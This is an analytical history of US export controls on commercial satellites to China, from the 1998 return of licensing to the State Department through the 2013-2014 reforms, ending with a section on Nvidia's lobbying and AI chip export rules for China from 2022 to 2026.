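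On September 17, House and Senate negotiators agreed to move licensing back to the State Department but not to ban satellite exports to China. Commerce Department officials had warned that Clinton might veto the bill because of its satellite provisions. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* reports that the White House decided to accept the bill after the negotiators weakened the House provisions. Berger reportedly still urged a veto.

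Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, welcomed the bill's $1.9 billion for peacekeeping in Bosnia, its funding for the missile defense program he had requested, and its repeal of a moratorium on the American military's use of antipersonnel mines. But he was "strongly opposed" to the satellite provision, which he thought was unnecessary for security and could hurt manufacturers. He pointed out that Congress had repeatedly supported Commerce licensing before 1996. Gingrich had been one of those supporters in 1993. Clinton asked Congress to repeal the provision before it took effect.

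### What the act required

The satellite provisions appear in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*.

Section 1511 is a "sense of Congress," a nonbinding statement of opinion. Congress declared that business interests must not come before national security and that satellites should be subject to the same controls as munitions. It also opposed any blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions for Chinese launches, which the administration had recently offered China. *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China* (Diamond, 1998) describes a proposal under which China would have fully adopted the international missile export controls and stopped all missile cooperation with Iran in return for a blanket waiver and a larger quota of American satellites to launch. China refused, partly because its missile trade was politically valuable.

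Section 1512 requires the president to certify to Congress, at least 15 days before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, that the export will not harm the American launch industry or "measurably improve" China's missiles or rockets, even through indirect technical benefits. Because satellites contain parts on the international list of missile technology, the State Department treats them as covered. The conference report said the certification was not meant to prohibit launches in China, and Clinton said he would follow that reading. In May 1999 he issued a certification covering satellite fuels and separation systems for Motorola's Iridium project.

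Section 1513 moved every satellite on the Commerce Control List to the Munitions List on March 15, 1999, along with related items such as fuel, test equipment and replacement parts. It did not affect licenses that Commerce had already issued or applications that exporters had filed by that date. It also let the State Department keep all the registration fees it collected from arms exporters, removing an earlier limit of $700,000. Congress evidently expected delays, since it required the secretary of state to report on whether the department had enough money and staff and on how it could shorten its reviews.

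Section 1514 contains the safeguards that deal most directly with what Hughes and Loral had done. For satellites that foreign countries launch, it requires:

- a technology transfer control plan that the secretary of defense approves, and an encryption plan that the director of the National Security Agency approves
- Defense Department monitors for all aspects of the launch, including technical discussions, at the exporter's expense
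- a State Department license for Americans who take part in any launch failure review, with monitors present and a separate control plan for the review
- advance notice to the Defense Department of every meeting with the launch company, and a certificate afterwards that the exporter gave such notice
- copies of license applications and technical assistance agreements for the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence, to verify that the stated user is genuine
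- notice to Congress whenever a department issues a license
- an annual report on monitoring, and a permanent staff trained to do it

These rules do not apply to launches in NATO countries and other major allies, or by their nationals.

Several of these requirements closed important gaps. Commerce had believed that charging companies for monitors would be an illegal license fee, but the act ordered companies to pay. A single Commerce official had cleared Hughes's Apstar-2 report, and an official in that position could no longer do so. The intelligence review was limited, since its stated purpose was to check the buyer, not the technology. Congress would get notice only when a department issued the license, too late to stop it. For the largest sales, however, moving satellites to the Munitions List also triggered the existing requirement for 30 days' advance notice.

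Congress could have adopted section 1514 and left the licenses with Commerce, since the section gives duties to the secretary of commerce as well as the secretary of state. Launch failure reviews already required a State Department license, as officials had confirmed when they wrote the 1996 rules. So the safeguards against another Loral case and the change of department were separate choices, and section 1513 added little to the controls on launch failure reviews.

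Section 1515 requires a detailed justification for every waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions for satellites. The justification must cover 13 subjects, including the satellite's militarily sensitive features, the monitoring plan and its cost, and why the launch serves national security. Nine of the 13 concern economics, such as jobs gained or lost in each state and the effect on the trade deficit with China, so Congress still wanted presidents to weigh commerce despite its declarations in section 1511.

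Two later sections strengthened other departments. Section 1521 created a senior Defense Department post to oversee technology security. Section 1522 gave Commerce ten business days to hand over export records when State, Defense, Energy or the CIA requested them for a security assessment. Commerce had held Hughes's Apstar-2 documents for almost three years before passing them to the Defense Department in July 1998.

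### Why the law passed

The scandal explains why Congress acted in 1998 better than the transfers do. The government had known about Loral's report since May 1996, when a trade newspaper mentioned it, and Congress did nothing about licensing for two years. In April 1998 the public learned of the criminal investigation, the waiver and the donor, all of which connected the president to the story. The House voted less than seven weeks after the first April article.

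Loral and Hughes's review of the failed launch does not explain why Congress moved licensing back to State. As Arms Control Today noted, the companies did that review before the 1996 transfer to Commerce, so reversing the transfer would not have prevented it. The idea came largely from officials who had opposed the transfer. In 1995, State, Defense and intelligence specialists had recommended that State keep licensing sensitive satellites. The *Times* printed extracts from their classified memorandum on May 17, 1998, three days before the House voted, which gave critics of the administration an earlier expert recommendation to cite.

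Some officials took their objections to investigators. Michael Maloof, a manager in the Defense Department's technology security office, reportedly kept a diary of disputed export cases, and the Cox Committee received his information in August 1998. He alleged that his own director, David Tarbell, had close ties to Hughes. Tarbell denied favoring the company, and the department's spokesman dismissed the complaints as "ideological differences." Lamb also sees a turf fight, in which the State Department used the scandal to regain authority it had never wanted to lose.

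But Congress went further than the specialists had asked. Section 1513 moved all satellites to the Munitions List, including the less sensitive half that the first Bush administration had given to Commerce. At the May hearing, Thompson had compared that transfer favorably with Clinton's because Bush had followed his experts' advice.

Being part of the defense bill helped the provision survive, because Clinton could stop it only by vetoing the whole bill, which authorized about $270 billion. Congress had already used a defense bill to tighten controls on powerful computers after Clinton loosened them in 1996. The defense bill mattered more in the Senate than in the House, where even the export ban had passed with more than enough votes to override a veto. The Senate had not voted on returning licensing to State before the conference, and a separate bill would have needed to win a vote there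 and possibly a second one to override a veto.

Lamb puts great weight on Clinton's impeachment and concludes that he had neither the time nor the political capital to resist. The House released part of the independent counsel's report on the Monica Lewinsky affair on September 11, six days before the conference agreement, and Clinton signed the defense act while the House was preparing to impeach him. The timing fits, but the negotiators dropped the export ban in the same week, which suggests that the veto threat still had some influence. The House had also passed its amendments in May, months before the report appeared.

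Republicans used the affair against Clinton. On July 14 Lott announced "interim judgments" that the administration's controls were "wholly inadequate" and that China had gained militarily. Richard Shelby, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the same day that his committee had not reached even a preliminary judgment. Democrats had also attacked satellite waivers when they did not hold the White House. In 1992 Al Gore, then the candidate for vice president, criticized Bush for approving Chinese launches of American satellites and called him an "incurable patsy" for dictators.

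Partisanship alone could not have produced a vote of 364 to 54. Both parties distrusted China, which had test-fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 and which American officials believed was still selling missile parts to Iran and Pakistan. Lamb describes a network of about 40 congressional aides, analysts, journalists and former intelligence officers who called themselves the Blue Team and campaigned against closer ties with Beijing. He argues that they cared intensely about the issue while their opponents were divided and distracted. He also believes that most members of Congress did not oppose closer ties. The history of the export ban supports this view, since members voted for the ban in May but their negotiators did not insist on keeping it in the final law.

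The satellite makers were very effective between 1993 and 1996 but had less influence in 1998, when the two most prominent were under criminal investigation. Reinsch (1998), in *Satellite Export Policy to China*, told two House committees that the administration's policy protected both national security and the economy, but he had fought for that policy himself. According to Lamb, the manufacturers were also reluctant to confront Congress because they belonged to large corporations with valuable defense contracts. Industry sources he could not name told him that opponents had threatened companies with license denials.

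Congress voted before the official investigations had produced any findings. The Cox Committee approved its classified report on December 30, more than ten weeks after Clinton signed the act. The committee endorsed what Congress had done, called for the State Department to license all satellites and launch failure reviews, and asked Congress to give the department enough staff to issue licenses promptly. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not publish its report until May 1999.

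### The handover

When Clinton signed the act, he said he would tell agencies to follow Commerce-style deadlines where the law allowed. The National Security Council reportedly coordinated with the satellite industry on a draft executive order that would have kept a role for Commerce, perhaps including a right to appeal State's decisions. On December 9 the chairmen of six congressional committees warned Clinton against "direct contravention" of the law.

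The secretary of state's plan, which reached Congress on January 21, 1999, largely gave the chairmen what they wanted. Commerce could comment on applications but not block them. The Defense Department could veto an export, and Commerce could not appeal. The State Department set itself a goal of 90 working days for each review.

On February 23 the administration rejected Hughes's export of a mobile telephone satellite to a consortium with Chinese military investors. State and Defense had objected to the export, while Commerce favored it. Officials feared that the Chinese army would be the real user of the satellite, whose antenna was about 40 feet wide. The refusal showed that the government could still block an export under Commerce licensing, at least once Congress was watching. Three weeks later, a rule published by the U.S. Department of State (1999) made commercial communications satellites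 munitions again.

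## What the stricter rules cost and how they were eased

From March 15, 1999, American companies needed the State Department's permission to export a commercial satellite to any country. Congress had tightened the rules because of China. However, the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the American space industry by the Departments of Defense and Commerce, found that allied countries bought 73 percent of the industry's exports in the mid-2000s. The rules therefore applied mostly to sales that few people in Washington considered dangerous.

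### One sale to an ally

Suppose an American manufacturer wanted to sell a $100 million communications satellite to a Dutch operator for launch on a European rocket. Before March 1999, it could market the satellite without a license. It usually needed no license to show the customer around its plant, answer a request for proposals or run acceptance tests. *Shifts in U.S. Export Controls Force Changes Upon Commercial Satellite Manufacturers* (Lihani, 1999), a lawyer's guide to the new rules, explained that at that time one Commerce Department license covered the finished satellite, even if some of its components were military.

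Under the State Department, the same sale went like this:

1. To bid, the company needed a license if its proposal contained technical data.
2. Before its engineers could discuss the design with the customer, State had to approve a technical assistance agreement, in which every party promised not to pass the data on.
3. Talks with the launch company also needed an approved agreement, because the rules now counted even the satellite's mass and electrical connections as controlled data.
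4. The satellite needed its own export license. At that price State also had to notify Congress, though for a NATO buyer the wait was 15 days instead of 30.
5. The company needed a license to give technical data to foreign insurers. If the launch failed, it needed approval to join the inquiry, and Lihani advised companies to apply for that at least six months before the launch.

If the Dutch operator had chosen a Russian rocket, the manufacturer would also have had to pay for Defense Department monitors.

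The stricter rules were especially hard on component makers, because many of their products now needed a license for the first time in several years. John Holum of the State Department acknowledged this in June 2000, in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2001). He thought licensing delays might be strengthening a European preference for European suppliers, since some buyers had shortened their deadlines for American bids. He also said that State had "neither sought nor welcomed" the return of satellite licensing, which is hard to reconcile with Lamb's account of a department using the scandal to regain lost authority.

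State tried to fix the problem for allies. From July 2000, a supplier could get a four-year license covering many shipments of parts and data to approved companies in NATO countries and eight other allied nations, and could send most of the paperwork after shipment. The arrangement did not apply to satellites that would be launched from China or Russia.

### How long companies waited

Holum reported that satellite licenses needing review by other agencies took an average of 70 working days in the first six months after the handover and 50 in the next eight. Licenses that State handled alone took 17 or 18. All the averages were under the department's 90-day goal, and some in the industry had predicted far worse.

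Schinasi's 2001 GAO comparison of the two departments found that in fiscal year 2000, State averaged 91 days on applications when it consulted other agencies, against 54 at Commerce. The overall averages were similar, at 46 calendar days for State and 50 for Commerce, but they covered every kind of export, and State decided two-thirds of its cases without consulting anyone. Space systems were among the categories that took State longest. State also had to send about 120 applications to Congress that year, and the fastest took 54 days.

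Average times also leave out much of what companies complained about. One sale now needed several approvals, some for steps that had previously needed none. A company could lose a bid if its engineers had to wait a few weeks for State to approve an agreement before they could talk to a customer. Companies also told the 2007 study that the average approval time for technical assistance agreements rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

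Companies reported that the State Department denied 67 of their license applications between 2003 and 2006, or about 1 percent. The department's licensing officers spent most of their time on exports the government was going to allow.

### What companies said it cost them

The 2007 study is the fullest source on the costs. An Air Force laboratory led it. The Commerce Department surveyed 274 space companies and business units, which were legally required to answer, and received 202 usable replies. The researchers divided the companies into prime contractors, subcontractors that make major components, and suppliers of simpler parts and materials. They compared the replies with launch records and industry revenue figures.

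The companies estimated that State Department licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in sales over four years. That was about 1 percent of American space revenue, because most of the industry's customers were domestic, but it was equivalent to about a sixth of the industry's foreign sales, which totaled roughly $14 billion in the same period. The estimate came from companies that wanted looser rules, and nobody could check whether each customer would otherwise have bought. But it excluded business that companies had never tried to win, and 16 percent of the companies said they had decided not to apply for licenses in future.

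Compliance cost the industry an average of $49 million a year, and small suppliers paid more in proportion to what they exported:

| | Compliance cost as a share of foreign sales, 2006 | Foreign sales per export control employee, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime contractors | 1.1% | $16.6 million |
| Subcontractors | 1.9% | $6.4 million |
| Suppliers of parts and materials | 7.7% | $1.3 million |

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* links export policy directly to small suppliers' poor finances, noting that they earned net margins of around 5 percent when high-technology manufacturers generally earned 9. The survey figures don't support compliance costs as the main explanation, since the smallest suppliers spent about $28 million on compliance in four years, less than half of 1 percent of their nearly $7 billion in total sales. Most small suppliers sold nearly everything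 in the United States, but a few that depended on exports may have suffered badly. The academy's paper describes start-ups that could not show foreign investors enough technical information to raise money.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research center, published a second study in February 2008. Chao (2009), one of the study's three chairmen, described its method to a House subcommittee. A working group of former defense and State Department officials, industry executives and a former congressman discussed the evidence until it agreed on 13 findings. The group concluded that subcontractors and small suppliers were hurt most, and that the controls had perhaps slowed other countries' space programs but had not stopped them. Some of those countries had been happy to buy American components until the rules gave them a reason to make their own.

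The two studies agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the CSIS group relied on data from the 2007 survey and included members from Lockheed Martin, Orbital Sciences and two component makers. The group's work was useful mainly for its judgment about the data's implications for security. Chao said the group had set economics aside because Congress had declared in 1998 that security should come first.

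### Did the rules cost American companies their lead?

Industry's most effective statistic was the American share of the world market. The 2007 study measured it in three ways:

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
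| Those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

All three fell after 1999, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the measure. In the late 1990s, American companies built most of the satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two telephone networks that each needed dozens of satellites in low orbit. That work ended once the networks were in place, regardless of the export rules. Leaving out low-orbit satellites cuts the fall in launches from 19 percentage points to ten. The revenue figures also include government satellites, many of which were never for export, so they are a poor measure of American companies' sales to foreign customers.

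The telecommunications slump that began around 2000 is another possible cause. Chao said the industry was still recovering from it and had more factories than work. But a slump reduces one country's market share only if it hurts that country's companies more than others. World satellite manufacturing revenue averaged about $10 billion a year both before and after the slump, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. The slump may have hurt American makers more because so many of them depended on the telephone networks, but it does not explain why European makers gained ground in geostationary satellites.

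European investment is a better explanation. European manufacturers introduced three new satellite platforms, the basic models they adapt for each customer, in the five years before the 2007 study. American companies had introduced none since 1999. European governments had paid directly for some of this commercial development, while the American government supported its industry only through military and civil contracts. Asked in the survey about barriers abroad, American companies named American export controls in 58 percent of their answers, but many also complained that Europeans preferred to buy from each other.

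These causes are hard to separate because the rules encouraged some of the investment. American companies said the European Space Agency had told its contractors to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid for competing products. Europe also had its own reasons to want a satellite industry, and nobody has measured how much less it would have spent if the Commerce Department had kept control of licensing.

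Satellites take several years to go from order to launch, so many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 were ordered under the old rules. The American share of geostationary satellites fell six percentage points in those years and only four more afterwards. Some of the decline therefore probably began before the new rules could have caused it.

Rockets are a rough comparison for satellites, because the State Department controlled them both before and after 1999. American rockets' share of the international commercial market fell from 40 percent in 1996–2000 to 20 percent in 2002–2006, which the researchers attribute mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit launches. American space companies could therefore lose half their share of a market even when the same department kept licensing their product.

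The ten-point fall in geostationary satellites is thus a better starting point than the 21-point fall in revenue, though the rules probably account for only part of it. Holum warned in 2000 against attributing every market development to American licensing. The 2007 researchers were less consistent, calling the arms regulations one of many factors in the industry's health but also concluding that the regulations had "directly or indirectly precipitated the global competition."

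### Satellites without controlled American parts

The "ITAR-free" satellite was the clearest sign that the rules were changing foreign behavior. Under the arms regulations, a foreign satellite containing even one Munitions List part needed American permission before its maker could export it again, and China could not get that permission. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, therefore offered a version of its Spacebus 4000 satellite that it said contained no such parts, so that Chinese rockets could launch it. The satellite still had some American components, but their suppliers had classified them as commercial or dual-use.

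ITAR-free satellites found buyers. China launched one, Apstar-7, in March 2012, and two months later the Pentagon itself leased capacity on it for communications in Africa. More than a third of the companies in the 2007 survey said ITAR-free products had affected their business.

The label turned out to be wrong. In August 2013, after a multiyear State Department investigation, Thales Alenia Space announced that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000, according to SpaceNews. The company had previously maintained that State was adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to stop satellite sales to China, and European Space Agency officials had said much the same. State agreed that the company had adequate export controls and that any violations were the suppliers'. Both sides had reasons to prefer this explanation, but the documents about one supplier support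 it.

The supplier was Aeroflex, a New York electronics company, which settled 158 alleged violations for $8 million that summer. State suspended half of the fine to account for the company's spending on compliance. Between 2001 and 2003, Aeroflex had shipped 100 chips to France for Spacebus 4000 satellites that were later launched from China. The chips were hardened against radiation, one of the nine militarily sensitive features, and customized for that satellite, so they were not generic parts. According to SpaceNews, Aeroflex had followed Commerce Department guidance in classifying its products, although only State could decide whether an item was a munition. Aeroflex had also asked State about one chip and learned that it was controlled, but had not applied the answer to similar chips.

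The State Department said the exports had harmed national security by giving China "a more reliable satellite capability." That may be true, but the satellites were commercial, and China would probably have bought similar ones without these chips. The episode is more instructive about enforcement. The rules had prompted a product designed to fall outside them, and for about a decade the government failed to notice that it was still covered.

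Controls on parts sometimes worked. Defense and State officials reported in 2012 that re-export rules had recently blocked China from buying a complete set of European imaging satellites because the satellites contained American technology.

### The campaign to change the law

Congress had put satellites on the Munitions List by statute, so the president could not remove them the way he could remove other dual-use goods, and the industry had to persuade Congress. Bills in 2000 and 2001 to return communications satellites to Commerce Department control failed, as did a 2004 proposal to let companies send marketing information to allies without a license.

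Trade associations did much of the later lobbying. Clayton Mowry, the director of the Satellite Industry Association, testified at the June 2000 hearing where Holum defended State's record. The Aerospace Industries Association endorsed the CSIS study the week it appeared, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008). John Douglas of that association had been a member of the study group, so the industry was partly endorsing its own work. The Space Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the space industry, cited the 2007 survey in a 2008 white paper. It asked Congress to modernize the arms regulations and concentrate on technologies that needed protection, not to abolish the regulations.

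This campaign was more modest than Hughes's in the 1990s. Armstrong had mainly stressed that a satellite was a commercial product. The industry and its allies now relied on Hughes's other argument, that losing foreign sales would weaken the companies that built military satellites. Chao told the House that 60 percent of the space industry's revenue came from national security work, and that the government would have to support the whole industry if companies could not sell abroad. He also said the drafters of the 1998 law had not meant to make every bolt on a satellite a munition.

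The campaigners also had allies in the Pentagon. In an April 2010 speech, Defense Secretary Robert Gates criticized unnecessary controls on parts like nuts and bolts. Congress had already requested an official assessment of satellite export control policy in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010. The Satellite Industry Association praised the interim version, which found the risks of moving communications satellites to Commerce Department control manageable (SpaceWar, *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy*, 2011).

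### The 2012 risk assessment

The Departments of Defense and State published their final assessment, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), in April 2012. Experts from the two departments, with help from NASA and the intelligence agencies, had reviewed the Munitions List entries for spacecraft item by item. They recommended returning to the president the power to decide which list satellites belonged on. Their opinion carried particular weight because specialists in the same departments had fought to keep sensitive satellites on the Munitions List in 1995.

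The officials proposed that Commerce license communications satellites without classified components, less capable imaging satellites, and most of the parts for both. Foreign suppliers already sold comparable products, so strict American controls could not keep such products from other countries. The officials still saw a risk that a country with little experience in space could use the satellites to build basic military communications or to jam other satellites.

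Their best evidence was the State Department's caseload. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and another 4 percent with conditions. It turned down or returned 0.3 percent, or about six applications, all for lack of information.

Monitoring was also badly matched to the risk. If a company launched a satellite on a Russian rocket, the 1998 law required monitors and physical security for a table that had held the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. But the law did not require monitors when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket. The Defense Department could monitor such talks, but only at its own expense. The officials asked for the freedom to send monitors where the risk was and charge companies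 for them.

They wanted to keep the existing controls on the kind of help that Hughes and Loral had given. They wrote that unauthorized transfers of expertise posed the greatest potential harm, and that an engineer's advice could be worth more to a foreign country than an American part it could take apart. The State Department would still control help with foreign launches and launch failures, even for satellites that moved to the Commerce Department.

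Moving parts off the Munitions List would have opened a way to sell them to China, because the Tiananmen sanctions still barred Chinese launches of American satellites but not sales of dual-use parts. Commerce rules also normally let a foreign company re-export a product without American permission if controlled American parts made up less than 25 percent of its value. The officials proposed a presumption that Commerce would refuse exports to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and that the 25 percent allowance would not apply. A European satellite with one specially designed American connector would still need a license to go to China, and Commerce would normally refuse it.

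### The 2013 act and the rules that followed

As in 1998, Congress used the defense authorization act to change the rules. President Obama signed the fiscal year 2013 version in January 2013. The act gave the president back the power to decide how to control satellite exports. But the act itself barred the government from allowing exports of satellites or related items to China, North Korea or state sponsors of terrorism, or launches there, unless the president granted a waiver in the national interest and notified Congress.

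In May 2014, State and Commerce published the new rules, which largely followed the 2012 proposals. Most took effect that November. Exporters could now send many parts to close allies without an individual license if they met conditions on who received them. State still controlled exports of military and intelligence satellites and the most capable imaging satellites, as well as help with foreign launches. In 2015, Loral's engineers would still have needed the State Department license they failed to get in 1996 to review another Chinese launch failure.

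The reform did not immediately make life easier for exporters. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies in *U.S. Government Announces Significant Changes to Export Controls on Spacecraft and Satellites* (2014) that they would first have to reclassify all their space products, software and technology. The move to Commerce did not lighten criminal penalties either. According to another law firm, Skadden (2014), a willful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison under either department's rules.

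Later changes eased the rules further. In January 2017 the two departments let Commerce license somewhat more powerful imaging satellites by raising the limit on telescope openings from 35 to 50 centimeters. In October 2024 Commerce removed license requirements for many space items going to Australia, Canada and Britain and eased them for more than 40 other countries, but it kept the restrictions on China.

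## How chip makers have pressed for exports to China, 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department, which licenses exports of AI chips and most commercial satellites, tightened its rules on selling the chips to China in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, then began loosening them that summer. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, built weaker products to fit the early rules and lobbied hard for the later loosening. Congress is now close to limiting the department's discretion by law, again through the defense authorization act.

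### The first limits and the chips built to fit them

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. On October 7 the Commerce Department turned that order into a general rule, under which officials would normally refuse such licenses. The stated aim was to keep the chips out of Chinese military systems and supercomputers.

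Under the rule, a chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

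The rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep a chip's processing power and slow down its links. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and legally sold the result in China as the A800. In 2023 it made a similar version of the H100, the H800, which was also legal.

The Commerce Department closed that gap on October 17, 2023. It dropped the link speed test, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a license. To stop companies from combining many smaller chips, it also limited performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimeters. A license was required for chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and for chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

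Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Its area was about 814 square millimeters, which gave it a density of 2.9, so it fell just below both limits. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100 could. Memory speed often matters more than processing power when a company runs a trained model for its users, so the H20 was more useful than you would expect from its score.

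Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned chip makers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip to get around her department's limits, she would restrict its export the next day. The department restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had redesigned to fit the limits, 16 months later. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $17.1 billion from customers in China and Hong Kong, about 13 percent of its revenue.

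### The H20's ban and return

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. But on July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses.

In August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for export licenses. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the payment into effect.

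The payment was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for license applications. In the 1990s the Commerce Department would not make satellite exporters pay for monitors because of a similar prohibition.

Chinese officials then discouraged the purchases Nvidia had worked to make possible. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and authorities urged Chinese firms to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter that ended in October.

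### Case-by-case sales of the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same processing score, which is more than six times the H20's. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The Commerce Department issued the rule on January 13, 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

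- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not leave American customers short.
- Shipments of the chip to China do not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chip before export.
- The buyer has procedures to stop unauthorized remote use, and the chip will not go to a military user.

The testing requirement also helped the government collect its share. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing. On January 14 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that included the H200. The government could therefore collect the money as an import tax, which the Constitution allows.

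| Date | Rule for China | Nvidia's main AI chip for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License for a score of 4,800 with links of 600 gigabytes a second | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | License for a score of 4,800, or less if performance density is high | H20 |
| April 2025 | License for the H20 and chips with similar memory or link speeds | None of comparable power |
| August 2025 | Licenses granted for the H20, with a 15 percent payment | H20, with few sales |
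| January 2026 | Case-by-case review up to a score of 21,000, with a 25 percent tariff | H200 |

The H200 has not restored Nvidia's business in China. By December 2026 the company had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it still made $2.4 billion there in one quarter from less advanced chips.

### Access to the president and the commerce secretary

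Huang has had more direct access to the president than most lobbyists, and several decisions followed soon after their meetings. He met Trump at the White House on July 10, 2025, four days before Nvidia announced the return of the H20, and met him again on December 3, five days before the H200 announcement. The *Financial Times* reported that national security officials were frustrated by his efforts to persuade Trump about the H200, according to Occhino's *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (2026).

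Trump had other reasons to agree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20's return was part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare earth magnets. The H200 decision came less than six weeks after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a trade truce. Huang's access to Trump had also once failed to prevent a restriction. In April 2025 he attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and NPR reported that the White House had then shelved its plan to restrict the H20, but the government restricted the chip on the day NPR published the story.

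Nvidia also gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom, according to the *Washington Post*. The company asked to remain anonymous, though Huang acknowledged the gift in October 2025 without stating the amount. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has connected the gift to Trump's later handling of the allegations against Huang. The gift is a reason to investigate, but nobody has produced evidence that it bought a decision on exports.

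Below Huang, Nvidia's main contact with the government was Tim Teter, its general counsel. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick (*Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*). He also supervises Nvidia's government affairs team (Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign*, 2026) and was apparently responsible for export compliance as well. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had told lawmakers that "the buck stops" with Teter on compliance (Stanciuc, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, 2026).

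Many companies put one executive in charge of both export compliance and lobbying, and doing so is not improper. But that executive has to decide whether to accept doubtful customers while arguing in Washington that the restrictions cost too many sales.

### The trade association

The Semiconductor Industry Association represents American chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. In July 2023 it publicly urged the Biden administration not to add further restrictions before consulting more widely with industry and experts. The same day, the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm were in Washington to meet senior officials. The administration still issued the October 2023 rule, although the consultation may have affected the details.

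On December 1, 2026, CBS News reported a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million by the association, not by Nvidia alone, to persuade federal lawmakers to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter, a longtime board member, helped direct the association's lobbying. The headline describes him as running the campaign and "overruling national security concerns," which is stronger than the article's statement that he "helped run" it.

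The total is a poor measure of Nvidia's influence because the association's members sell many kinds of chips, most of which have nothing to do with AI. An association can also present one firm's interest as the position of a whole industry, which no single company can do. If Teter steered the association toward Nvidia's priorities, that would matter more than the amount it spent.

Nvidia also lobbies in its own name, and *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that its federal filings list individual chip bills. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in that year's defense bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out. Banks told Huang in December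 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and "hired dozens of lobbyists" to make him abandon the bill. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks attributed to him, according to Faisal.

### The argument that sales keep China dependent

Nvidia mainly argues that export controls push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips. AI developers write much of their software with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and moving to another company's chips takes time and money. If developers stay with Nvidia, the company argues, American companies will set the world's technical standards, and the profits will pay for the next generation of American chips. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

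Lutnick adopted the same reasoning. In July 2025 he said the United States should sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack," while keeping the best products at home. Satellite makers in the 1990s had mostly argued that China could buy from Europe instead. Nvidia goes further and argues that the exports themselves would give the United States power over China.

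The claim has two weak points. Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls, and set up a national investment fund for that purpose in 2014. China's response to the H20 suggests that Chinese officials understood the risk of dependence and were willing to turn down American chips to avoid it.

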